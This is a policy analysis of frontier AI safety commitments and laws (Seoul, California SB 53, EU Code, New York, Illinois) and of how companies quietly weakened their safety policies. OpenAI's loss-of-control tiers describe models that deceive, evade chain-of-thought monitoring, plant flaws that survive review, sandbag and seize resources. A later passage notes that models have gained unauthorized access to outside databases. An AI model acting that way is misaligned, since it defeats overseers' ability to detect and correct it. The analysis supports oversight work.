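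A word that sounded too much like science fiction for Washington in 2023 was the official term for ordinary AI three years later, so officials who use it are not necessarily worried. The British and American governments dropped "safety" from their institutes' names within four months of each other, but the institutes ended up very different. An institute's mandate, publications and independence are much better evidence of what it does than its name.

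### What is left of the Seoul promises

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI all signed the Seoul commitments and still publish frontier safety policies, so the promise to have a policy has lasted among the leading developers. However, the three companies whose policies have existed longest have all weakened their promise to stop.

| Seoul promise | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
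| Set thresholds for severe risks | Yes | Yes | Yes, but without defining "severe" |
| Don't deploy if risks stay too high | Firm protections for known weapons risks; otherwise delay in two situations that depend on competitors | Yes, but a rival's conduct can change the required safeguards | Yes, but rivals' models count in judging the risk of misuse |
| Don't develop if risks stay too high | Delay in the same two situations | Halt at the critical level until adequate safeguards are specified | No general promise to halt |

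Meta's rule on high-risk models still keeps the deployment half in a fairly strict form.

Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment is the clearest departure from the Seoul text. The company could answer that the text let it choose its own thresholds, and that a risk may be tolerable if pausing would leave the world no safer. That reading is possible, but with thresholds that flexible, the Seoul promise could never force a company to stop while a careless rival continued. Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless signed the Paris Declaration in November 2026, which cites the Seoul commitments as part of the groundwork for further cooperation.

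The Seoul text also let companies change their approach as the science developed, provided they published updates and gave their reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI did this for their main revisions, although neither explained every change. xAI did not explain its August 2025 revision. It fell short of one of the easiest Seoul promises to keep, since an explanation would not have required it to delay a model or share secrets.

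## Laws that require a published safety policy

Since 1 January 2026, California has been able to fine a large AI developer for failing to follow its own safety policy. The European Union also expects developers of the most advanced models to keep such a policy and show it to a regulator. California would now require a published justification for a revision like xAI's in August 2025 if the changes were material. But companies still decide most of what they promise in their policies. Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate documents to comply with these laws and continue to treat their older policies as voluntary.

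### The stricter bill that failed

In 2024, California's legislature passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, formally the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. It covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train, and a California State Assembly analysis describes duties that began before training. A developer would first have needed the ability to shut the model down completely. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, and it would have had to hire outside auditors every year.

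The restriction on release would have put something close to a pause commitment into law, and courts rather than the company would have interpreted the standard.

Technology companies fought the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, Newsom argued that it overreached and applied stringent standards to basic AI functions. Critics also objected that if the state couldn't update the bill's threshold, the law might cover routine models while missing smaller ones that became dangerous through more efficient training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

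Newsom then commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and SB 53 followed from it. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, describes SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law. A California Legislature analysis called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor". Lawmakers narrowed it further before passing it. An earlier draft required annual outside audits from 2030, according to the California State Assembly, but the final law only requires a company to describe how it uses outside assessors.

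### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, and the risks of internal use, such as a model getting around oversight. The law sets no minimum standard for the approach, so a company could choose a threshold that no model is likely to reach for years.

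The law also imposes these duties:

- Revisions: a large developer reviews its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.
- Releases: with each new frontier model, it publishes summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved.
- Internal use: it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.
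- Incidents: any frontier developer reports a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- Honesty: developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith.
- Employees: developers may not retaliate against staff responsible for these risks who report a serious danger or a violation. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous way to raise concerns.

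The law does not define "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025). A company has to explain why it made such a change, but does not have to list what it changed. Zhu regards the lack of a required list as the main gap, because a company can publish good reasons for a revision and still leave readers to find the weakened promises themselves.

Employees can sue over retaliation, but only the state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million minimum, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. Penalties for several violations could add up, but the law doesn't specify how to count violations.

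### What the EU Code requires

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk. Stelling and colleagues explain that these companies can show compliance by signing the Code of Practice. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties.

Signatories to the Code must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offense; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. California's law also mentions loss of control, but the Code is more explicit about its possible sources, including misalignment, deception, self-replication, resistance to having goals modified, and power-seeking.

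The Code is also more specific about what a policy must contain. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy based mainly on the Code, shows what this involves. For each risk, the company does the following:

1. It defines tiers of capability, including at least one that its models have not reached.
2. It describes the safeguards a model needs at each tier.
3. It explains how it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
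4. It estimates when its models may reach higher tiers.

The company also chooses points during development at which to run quicker tests, and assigns responsibility for each risk. When it updates the policy, it records what changed and why in a changelog, and within five business days gives the new text to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models.

A European regulator may therefore see a change weeks before the Californian public does, but the European public may see less of the policy, because companies there can publish just a summary. In California, companies must publish the framework itself, although they can redact trade secrets and security details if they explain the redactions.

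### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

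New York's amended RAISE Act closely follows California's SB 53 in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Davis Polk's summary says large developers must implement, publish and follow a framework. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that lawmakers adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of the original amounts, or $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

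New York's RAISE Act is stricter than California's law in two respects. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York's Department of Financial Services also has broad power to write rules under the act, whereas California gave no agency express power to set minimum standards for frameworks.

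Illinois's SB 315, enacted in 2026, requires large developers to hire independent auditors, one of the duties that California had abandoned. California's SB 53 already requires an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) credits Illinois with going beyond California by requiring one.

OpenAI has endorsed the state laws as the basis for a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Congress could still replace them with a weaker standard, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

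### Does California or the EU require a pause?

California's SB 53 requires a company to describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, but the law does not require any particular decision. If a company wrote a pause commitment into its framework, California could fine it for breaking that commitment, but only while the commitment remained in the text.

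The EU Code requires a company to hold a model back if the company itself judges the risk unacceptable, but it sets no fixed level of danger at which development must stop. In METR's sample policy, development, release or use "proceeds only when corresponding risk is deemed acceptable". As with the Seoul promise, the company chooses the standard, but under the Code it must explain that standard to a regulator.

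| | California, SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Company chooses | Company chooses, with at least one tier not yet reached |
| After a change | Publish new text and justification within 30 days, if material | Keep a changelog; send the update to the AI Office within five business days |
| What the public sees | The framework, with redactions | At least a summary, where necessary |
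| Duty to hold back a model | None, unless the company's framework contains one | If the company judges the risk unacceptable |

### Anthropic's compliance document

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, becoming the first major AI company to detail its plans for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said the document would serve as its framework for SB 53 and other regulations, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its "voluntary safety policy" and could go beyond or differ from the law.

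The two documents now cover different risks. Anthropic says in its list of voluntary commitments that the Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The compliance document also covers cyber offense, radiological and nuclear threats, and harmful manipulation. It overlaps with the voluntary policy on sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Anthropic's promises on cyberattacks may therefore be easier to enforce than its promise to delay a highly capable model.

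Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy may also count as a framework under SB 53, which defines one as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. California might therefore argue that both the policy and the compliance document bind Anthropic, though it's unclear whether a court would agree. The law's ban on misleading statements is broader. If Anthropic falsely claimed in a Risk Report that it had carried out a safety test, the state could seek a fine even if the report had nothing to do with the compliance document.

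### OpenAI's compliance document

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 and described it as applying relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to "specific regulatory obligations". The document serves as OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its policy under the EU Code. The AI Office may therefore have a fuller version.

OpenAI defines the loss-of-control tiers by combining what a model can do with how well it can hide what it is doing:

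| Tier | Ability | Concealment | One of OpenAI's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks, but below expert level | Deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios | May subtly underperform when told to |
| 2 | Broadly equals a human expert on complex, sustained tasks | Reliably evades many kinds of tests, including chain-of-thought monitoring | Inserts software flaws that survive expert review |
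| 3 | Surpasses the most expert humans on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control | Acquires resources despite active countermeasures |

A model that was mediocre at complex projects but very good at hiding its behavior would not clearly belong to any tier. OpenAI's list of causes is also shorter than the EU's. It includes misalignment, deception and self-improvement, but leaves out self-replication, resistance to having goals modified, and power-seeking. The example of acquiring resources partly covers these omissions.

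The consequences are looser than the definitions. OpenAI's general rule is that it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high until further safeguards "sufficiently minimize" that risk. On continued development, OpenAI says only that it may approve it when the risk is acceptable.

| | Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model that can devise and carry out new cyberattacks on hardened targets | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No deployment if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
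| Persuasion or manipulation | No longer tracked | Named as a risk, without tiers |
| A rival releases a dangerous model with weaker safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its own, under conditions | No such provision |

OpenAI copied the definition of its most dangerous level for cyberattacks almost word for word from its voluntary policy into its compliance document, but left out the explicit requirement to halt development. If it continued developing a model at that level without adequate safeguards, it would clearly break the voluntary policy, but it is less certain that it would break the compliance document.

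Other changes make the new document stricter. It includes manipulation, probably because the EU Code lists that risk. It also has no competitor clause, so it doesn't give OpenAI written permission to relax its safeguards because of a rival.

### Does the law preserve commitments?

Anthropic (2025) argued that SB 53 ensures companies can't quietly abandon their transparency commitments later, as models improve or competition grows. The law does make it much harder to stop publishing a safety policy altogether. It also requires one from companies that had done less voluntarily, and Lawfare gives xAI as an example.

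The law does not preserve the contents of a policy in the same way. SB 53 had been in force for less than eight weeks when Anthropic replaced its pause commitment with a duty to delay in two situations. The commitment was in Anthropic's voluntary policy. If it had been in the compliance document, Anthropic could still have deleted it, as long as it published the new text and a justification within 30 days.

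SB 53 may not stop companies from changing their frameworks quietly. Zhu found that Anthropic had published four versions of its compliance document by July 2026 and removed the first three from the website that hosts them. Anthropic lists its changes in a changelog, but readers can't check the list against the earlier texts. SB 53 requires companies to publish a modified framework but doesn't require them to keep the old one available. Zhu also found no published account of any of xAI's four revisions up to 30 June 2026. That doesn't prove a violation, since some revisions predate the law and a company has 30 days to explain a material change.

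Enforcement also depends on someone noticing when a company breaks its promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Anthropic (2026), which had endorsed SB 53, wrote in June that transparency alone was "not sufficient for advanced AI".

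Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's SB 53. They see the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. But they also conclude that California must strengthen its ability to evaluate models and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

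SB 53's limits on which incidents developers must report are a real weakness. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that models have already gained unauthorized access to outside databases. If a model did this and nobody was hurt, its developer might not have to report it under SB 53 unless the incident met the law's tests for catastrophic harm or deception.

The summary of the Carnegie report mentions no fine or lawsuit under SB 53. This is weak evidence of how well companies have complied, because most of the official evidence is not public. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first anonymized report on incidents is not due until 2027.

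Several of the report's contributors know the subject well but are not entirely disinterested, because they have since moved to organizations with a stake in the law. One writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another at Anthropic, and one of the advisers at OpenAI.

### Does the law encourage vague promises?

Suppose one company promises that outside experts will test every new model for three weeks, and another says that it "may consult outside experts as appropriate". If the first company allows only two weeks, it has violated its framework and California can fine it. The second can skip outside testing without violating its own, so a cautious lawyer would recommend the second wording.

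OpenAI's compliance document contains a similar sentence, "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts". OpenAI also assigns its legal department to oversee updates to the document. Where the law is specific, however, OpenAI firmly commits to publishing a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update and to assessing the framework at least every 12 months. Its wording is loosest on outside testing and on when to stop, where California law requires only a description.

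This fits the theory that legal liability encourages vagueness, but doesn't prove it. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" throughout company policies written before SB 53 took effect. They also note that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation of a company's own framework. OpenAI's voluntary policy already relied on a judgment about whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk, so that phrase did not come from California's law.

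The small fines should also limit the effect. A $1 million penalty gives a leading developer little financial reason to weaken a promise it wants to make, though a public lawsuit might worry it more. The fine also gives the developer little incentive to keep a promise that has become expensive.

Regulators could reduce the advantage of vague wording by requiring more detail. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California still has to settle several questions, including how detailed frameworks should be. New York's Department of Financial Services may be better placed to settle that question, because it can write rules under the RAISE Act.

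## What systematic counts of the changes show

AI companies weakened, removed or relocated three quarters of the existing safety commitments that they changed in substance between 2023 and mid-2026. They also added many new ones, so weakenings make up slightly less than half of all the changes. Readers who relied only on the companies' own accounts of their revisions would have missed 30 to 64 percent of the changes, depending on how clearly an account must describe a change to count as disclosing it.

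These figures come from Zhu's *Silent Revision*, which compares successive policies commitment by commitment. A count helps check close reading, because anyone looking for weakened promises in a long policy will find some striking ones, whether or not they are typical.

### Rules for counting changes

Zhu collected the policies of the twelve developers that had published one after the Seoul summit, 43 versions in all. The collection also includes nine companion documents and every revision account, meaning a company's own statement of what it changed. Twelve pairs of consecutive versions, from seven companies, went into the main count. They contain 710 commitments, which Zhu coded in five steps:

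1. Identify each commitment. This is any statement in which the company binds itself to a practice, from "must" down to "may", including descriptions of what it already does.
2. Look for its counterpart in the next version, even if the company has reworded it or moved it to another section.
3. Decide whether the change is material. It is if it alters the scope, the trigger, who acts, how firmly the company binds itself, what it discloses or what consequence follows.
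4. Record the outcome. The company may have retained, strengthened, weakened or removed the commitment, or relocated it to a companion document or a list of recommendations. A commitment with no predecessor counts as added.
5. Check whether somebody who read only the revision account would learn of the change. It is "announced" if the account makes its direction clear, "partially announced" if the account names the commitment or its group but not what happened to it, and "silent" otherwise.

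The result of the third step can depend on small differences in wording. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" counts as a material change, but dropping an item introduced by "for example" does not. By that rule, Google's removal of its "2x" example would not have counted on its own. Zhu still codes the threshold as weakened, which seems right because Google also dropped the fixed baseline.

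Seven other revisions are missing from the main count, including Google DeepMind's first and five by Anthropic for which the company published a redline.

### Tracing one promise

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI wrote that it would "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models, so that outsiders could help test them more deeply. This is a commitment at the firmest level because OpenAI is the subject of the sentence and "will" is the verb. Zhu categorizes it as third-party involvement.

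The first round of coding found no counterpart to OpenAI's promise of access in the 2025 version and recorded it as removed. When a language model repeated the coding three times, all three runs matched the promise to a clause on third-party evaluation that OpenAI applies at its own discretion. Zhu accepted the match and changed the outcome to "weakened". The change is material either way, because OpenAI no longer firmly promises the access.

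None of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog for the 2025 version mentions access for outside researchers or governments, and neither does the announcement. The final code for this change is therefore "silent weakening."

The headline figure combines "removed" and "weakened", so the dispute over which label applies doesn't change it. The distinction does matter to an outside researcher asking OpenAI for access, who can still cite a clause, though it no longer promises access.

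### Have the policies become weaker?

Companies materially changed 306 existing commitments in the twelve revisions. They weakened, removed or relocated 230 of them, or 75 percent. The share stays between 67 and 78 percent when any one company is excluded. Zhu codes 54 changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakened, and excluding these lowers the share to 70 percent.

The choice of what to divide by has a much larger effect. The 75 percent excludes 173 commitments that had no predecessor. It also excludes the commitments that companies left alone. The 230 weakenings can therefore yield three quite different percentages:

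| Compared with | Total | Share weakened, removed or relocated |
|---|---|---|
| Existing commitments that changed materially | 306 | 75% |
| All material changes, including additions | 479 | 48% |
| All existing commitments, changed or not | About 537 | 43% |

The first percentage shows which way companies moved when they changed a commitment. The second is a better guide to whether revisions mostly loosened the policies or built them up. The third comes closest to the chance that a given commitment would be weaker after the next revision. Companies left 43 percent of commitments materially unchanged, about the same share as they weakened, and strengthened the remaining 14 percent. Excluding repeated revisions of the same policy would raise the unchanged share slightly. Excluding two xAI drafts published ten days apart, in which 41 of 42 commitments stayed the same, would lower it.

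Additions are mostly irrelevant to the question of what became of the promises made in 2023. They matter more for judging a policy as a whole. A third of them come from Meta's 2026 revision.

The table below gives the count for each revision. "Missed" is the share of all material changes, including additions, that a reader could not identify from the revision account. The strict figure counts partially announced changes as missed, but the lenient figure does not.

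| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Missed, strict | Missed, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
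| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, two drafts of February 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No account | No account |
| xAI February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | No account | No account |
| xAI August to December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | No account | No account |
| xAI December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account | No account |

The rows contain one more strengthened commitment than Zhu's total implies, but this doesn't change the percentages. The count of additions for Naver, a South Korean internet company, is probably too high because only an English summary of its 2024 policy is public.

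Nine of the twelve revisions weakened more commitments than they strengthened. The exceptions are Meta's revision, Google DeepMind's latest one and a small one by xAI. The imbalance is greatest at OpenAI and in Anthropic's version 3.0, where 56 of 60 changed commitments became weaker.

### How much the companies disclosed

Eight of the revisions came with an account of what had changed. These revisions contain 392 material changes, of which the companies announced 36 percent, partially announced 34 percent and did not identify 30 percent. The strict rate of 64 percent combines the partially announced and unidentified changes.

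Microsoft's changelog entry on its less frequent policy reviews is a typical partial announcement because it gives the subject of the change but not the direction. A regulator with time to compare the texts could use such a note to find the change, so the lenient rate is fair for that purpose. Most changelog readers hope to avoid that comparison, so the strict rate is more realistic for them.

Both rates also depend on the unit of counting. If a company changes five commitments in one section and its changelog describes only one, the other four count as missed. When Zhu instead counts whole sections and treats a section as announced if the account announced any change in it, the strict rate falls to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent.

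Longer accounts were not much more complete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 had more than 14,000 words but left 58 of 86 changes unidentified on the strict reading. Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 had 358 words and the lowest rate of unidentified changes. Accounts with more separate items tended to omit less, though eight revisions are too few to establish this. A redline avoids omissions by marking every change to the text. Zhu traced Anthropic's redline from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found all five material changes marked, whereas the two prose accounts published with it omitted two of them. But a redline marks a moved comma in the same way as a deleted promise, so the reader still has to work out which changes matter.

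The main count leaves out all revisions with a redline, so the 64 percent figure applies only to revisions that companies documented less well. Including Anthropic's five redlined revisions would lower the overall rate, but probably not by much if the others were as small as the one Zhu traced.

Companies seem to have disclosed strengthened commitments more clearly than weakened ones. On the strict reading, readers would have missed 70 percent of weakenings (130 of 187) and 52 percent of strengthenings (28 of 54). On the lenient reading, they would have missed 33 and 30 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Companies therefore mentioned the subject of a weakened commitment about as often as that of a strengthened one, but were less likely to make clear which way the weakened commitment had changed.

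If weakenings and strengthenings were equally hard to identify, the standard test gives a 2.2 percent probability of a gap this large on the strict reading. That test treats each change as independent, but many come from the same revision and changelog, so comparing whole revisions is safer. Weakenings were harder to identify in seven of the eight revisions. If either result were equally likely in each revision, seven or more would occur about 3.5 percent of the time. But some of those seven are very weak evidence, because OpenAI's revision had only two strengthenings and the rates in Anthropic's version 3.0 were nearly equal, at 77 and 75 percent.

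### How far to trust the coding

A model from Anthropic's Claude family made the first pass at coding all 710 commitments. Zhu reviewed 244 of its codings individually and accepted the other 466 after checking a sample of 45. Claude then repeated the coding three times, and Zhu re-examined the 249 rows on which any run disagreed. Two other Claude models separately coded a sample of 50.

No second person coded anything independently. Zhu wrote the rules, held the hypothesis being tested and settled the disputes, and acknowledges this as the study's most serious limitation. Agreement among models from one family shows that the rules give consistent results, but the models could all make the same mistakes. The models were also made by one of the companies whose policies they coded.

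The two models that coded the sample agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material and which way it went. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement was above 0.9 for both. On whether a company had announced the change, agreement was about 0.6, below the 0.667 that researchers commonly require for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreement was over whether a change was announced or partially announced.

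The 75 percent figure is therefore much more reliable than the gap between 70 and 52 percent, which depends on the distinction that coders found hardest to draw. The lenient rate is also less stable than the strict rate. It fell from 53 to 30 percent as Zhu re-examined the codes, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent.

### Structural secrecy or decoupling?

Zhu uses the results to compare two theories of why companies would leave changes out of their accounts. The first is "structural secrecy", from Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle disaster, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Vaughan argued that work in a large organization is so specialized that no group within it sees how many small departures from the rules have built up. For a safety policy, this theory implies that the people who write the changelog record the changes they meant to make. If they set out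 to simplify the rules on safeguards, they will report the simplification and may never notice that it made a duty optional.

John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977) described "decoupling", in which an organization shows outsiders a formal structure that differs from what it does. A company that did this would advertise its new safety measures and say less about the duties it had loosened.

| | Structural secrecy | Decoupling |
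|---|---|---|
| Why changes go unreported | The writers don't notice them | Reporting them would spoil the display |
| Which changes go unreported | Those outside the writers' main themes, in either direction | Mostly weakenings |
| Evidence in favor | Companies named only the group for a third of changes | On the strict reading, readers miss weakenings more often |
| Evidence against | The gap between weakenings and strengthenings, if it is real | No such gap on the lenient reading |

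Zhu concludes that the partial announcements fit structural secrecy and that the difference in direction fits decoupling. The first conclusion is reasonable, though a company that wanted to hide a weakening could also describe it in general terms. The second is shakier because it relies on the less reliable codes. Companies mentioned the subject of weakenings about as often as the subject of strengthenings, whereas one would expect them to mention weakenings less often if they were trying to keep readers from looking.

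The difference could also have a simpler explanation. Zhu notes that the people who write changelogs may just be enthusiastic about the new measures, many of which they probably designed, and so describe them in detail without meaning to distract anybody from the rest. Earlier drafts or interviews with the writers could help distinguish between these explanations, but the published texts alone can't show what anyone noticed or intended.

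The comparison also stretches Meyer and Rowan's theory. They wrote about the gap between formal structure and daily work, but a policy and its changelog are both formal documents. A direct test of decoupling would compare the policy with what staff do when a model reaches a threshold.

Readers get an incomplete account from the companies whether the cause is inattention or embarrassment. Zhu proposes closing the gap in the disclosure laws by requiring companies to list each material change and its direction. This would help in either case, because companies would have to look for changes they hadn't noticed and would have less room to be vague about those they had.

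### Scoring whole policies

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, measured how complete policies were at one point in time, whereas Zhu measures how they changed. They scored twelve policies on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion covers a specific practice, such as stating a limit on acceptable risk, and policies score higher for firm promises than for discretionary ones.

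Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33 and a median of 18. The scores are low partly because they are measured against a standard that older industries took decades to reach. But a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 percent, so much of the shortfall comes from omitting practices that at least one competitor had already written down.

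Stelling and colleagues found that companies' safeguards were weakest for loss of control. The median score for measures that would give positive evidence of a model's safety was 6 percent, and the highest, OpenAI's, was 30 percent. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do. No company scored above 50 percent on promises to halt development when safeguards fall short. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on processes for finding previously unknown risks, and the other three scored at most 10 percent.

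Anthropic's score is for version 2.2, so it does not reflect the weaker duty to delay in version 3.0. Stelling and colleagues did rescore Google DeepMind and xAI after the companies revised their policies in 2025, and both lost points on several criteria. For example, xAI's new wording lowered its scores for outside testing and emergency procedures.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers later policies and a much wider range of company behavior. Seven outside experts graded nine companies, using evidence collected up to 3 June. For safety policies alone, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Grades were lower for "existential safety", which covers strategy and research for controlling very advanced AI, and no company received above a D+.

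The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The policy texts support the finding for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The evidence is more mixed for OpenAI, which still promises to halt development at the critical level but may adjust the required safeguards in response to a rival. The finding is weakest for Meta, because the clearest change to its rules concerned release rather than development.

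The versions behind the two sets of scores are easy to confuse:

| Company | Version scored by Stelling and colleagues | Version in the AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.2 | 3.2, and the March 2026 compliance document |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Meta | 1.1 | 1.1 and 2 |
| xAI | August 2025 | August 2025 |

xAI had replaced its August 2025 policy in December, so the Future of Life Institute graded a text that was already out of date. The difference may be small, because Zhu found only nine material changes in that revision, and most of them were additions.

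The institute behind the grades has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share that concern, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. One of them, David Krueger, initiated the 2023 statement on extinction. These views give little reason to doubt the finding on pause pledges, which anyone can check against the policies. They matter more for the grades, because the reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators and their individual grades are confidential. Mistral, which received an F, told Axios that the method penalizes companies whose customers can download a model and add their own controls.

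Anthropic came first in both assessments even though Zhu found that nearly all the existing commitments it changed in version 3.0 became weaker. Anthropic had started with more detailed promises than most companies, so it could weaken many of them and still have the most complete policy. A company that had promised very little would have little to weaken, so it could look steady in Zhu's count and still score badly in both assessments.

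### Importance and compliance

Zhu gives every commitment the same weight, so Anthropic's change to its pause commitment counts as much as Microsoft's change to its review schedule. Suppose a company drops its one promise to stop training a dangerous model and strengthens its nine promises to report on different subjects. In a count that weights these changes equally, 90 percent of them strengthen the policy, but most people worried about existential risk would consider the new policy worse.

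Stelling and colleagues use weights, which only partly solve this problem because someone has to choose them. Stelling and colleagues ranked Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while the Future of Life Institute's reviewers put Google DeepMind ahead on safety policies. The two assessments covered different versions of the companies' policies, but they also used different methods. Stelling and colleagues also gave credit for having a threshold without judging whether it was low enough to catch a dangerous model in time.

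Zhu's categories provide limited evidence that companies may have been more open about some of the changes that mattered most. Readers would have missed 53 percent of changes to the consequences of a test result, the category that includes most promises to pause, compared with 78 percent of changes to governance. For instance, Anthropic explained at length why it was giving up unilateral commitments in version 3.0, but never mentioned that it had also stopped promising to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. But Zhu did not test the difference between categories, and Anthropic's account of version 2.0 did not identify an important change, from a general promise to pause or delay to one that allowed interim measures.

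A count of promises also can't show whether anyone kept them. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. OpenAI weakened its written promise of outside access, yet the Future of Life Institute credited it in 2026 for strong external testing. Some of that testing finished only after OpenAI's staff had been using the model widely.

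## What companies did when a threshold was reached

Since 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have each reached a threshold in their own policies, or come close enough that outsiders said they had. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to a new model, days after narrowing one of those safeguards. xAI released a model that scored far above the company's limit for dishonesty. In 2026 OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model, citing its written rules, and then shelved a later model, though the rules may not have required this. In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, for which its policy mainly calls for disclosure.

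### Anthropic and Claude Opus 4, May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Its policy required them unless it could show that the model was far enough below the threshold of seriously helping amateurs make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic couldn't show this, although it also hadn't established that the model had reached the threshold.

Eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the security half of the standard. ASL-3 no longer required Anthropic to protect the weights from theft by employees with any access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic called the change minor and described these employees as sophisticated insiders. It said that theft contributes little to the risk from amateur weapon makers, and that the dangers of a model able to do an entry-level researcher's job don't depend on theft.

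Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected the day after the release. Nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees had this kind of access, and Greenblatt thought it could be a large share of the technical staff. Criminals often break in by taking over an insider's account, so a standard that doesn't cover those insiders may not stop criminals. Greenblatt also pointed out that ASL-3 security has to protect every model up to the next level, including some that could speed up AI research considerably and would be well worth stealing.

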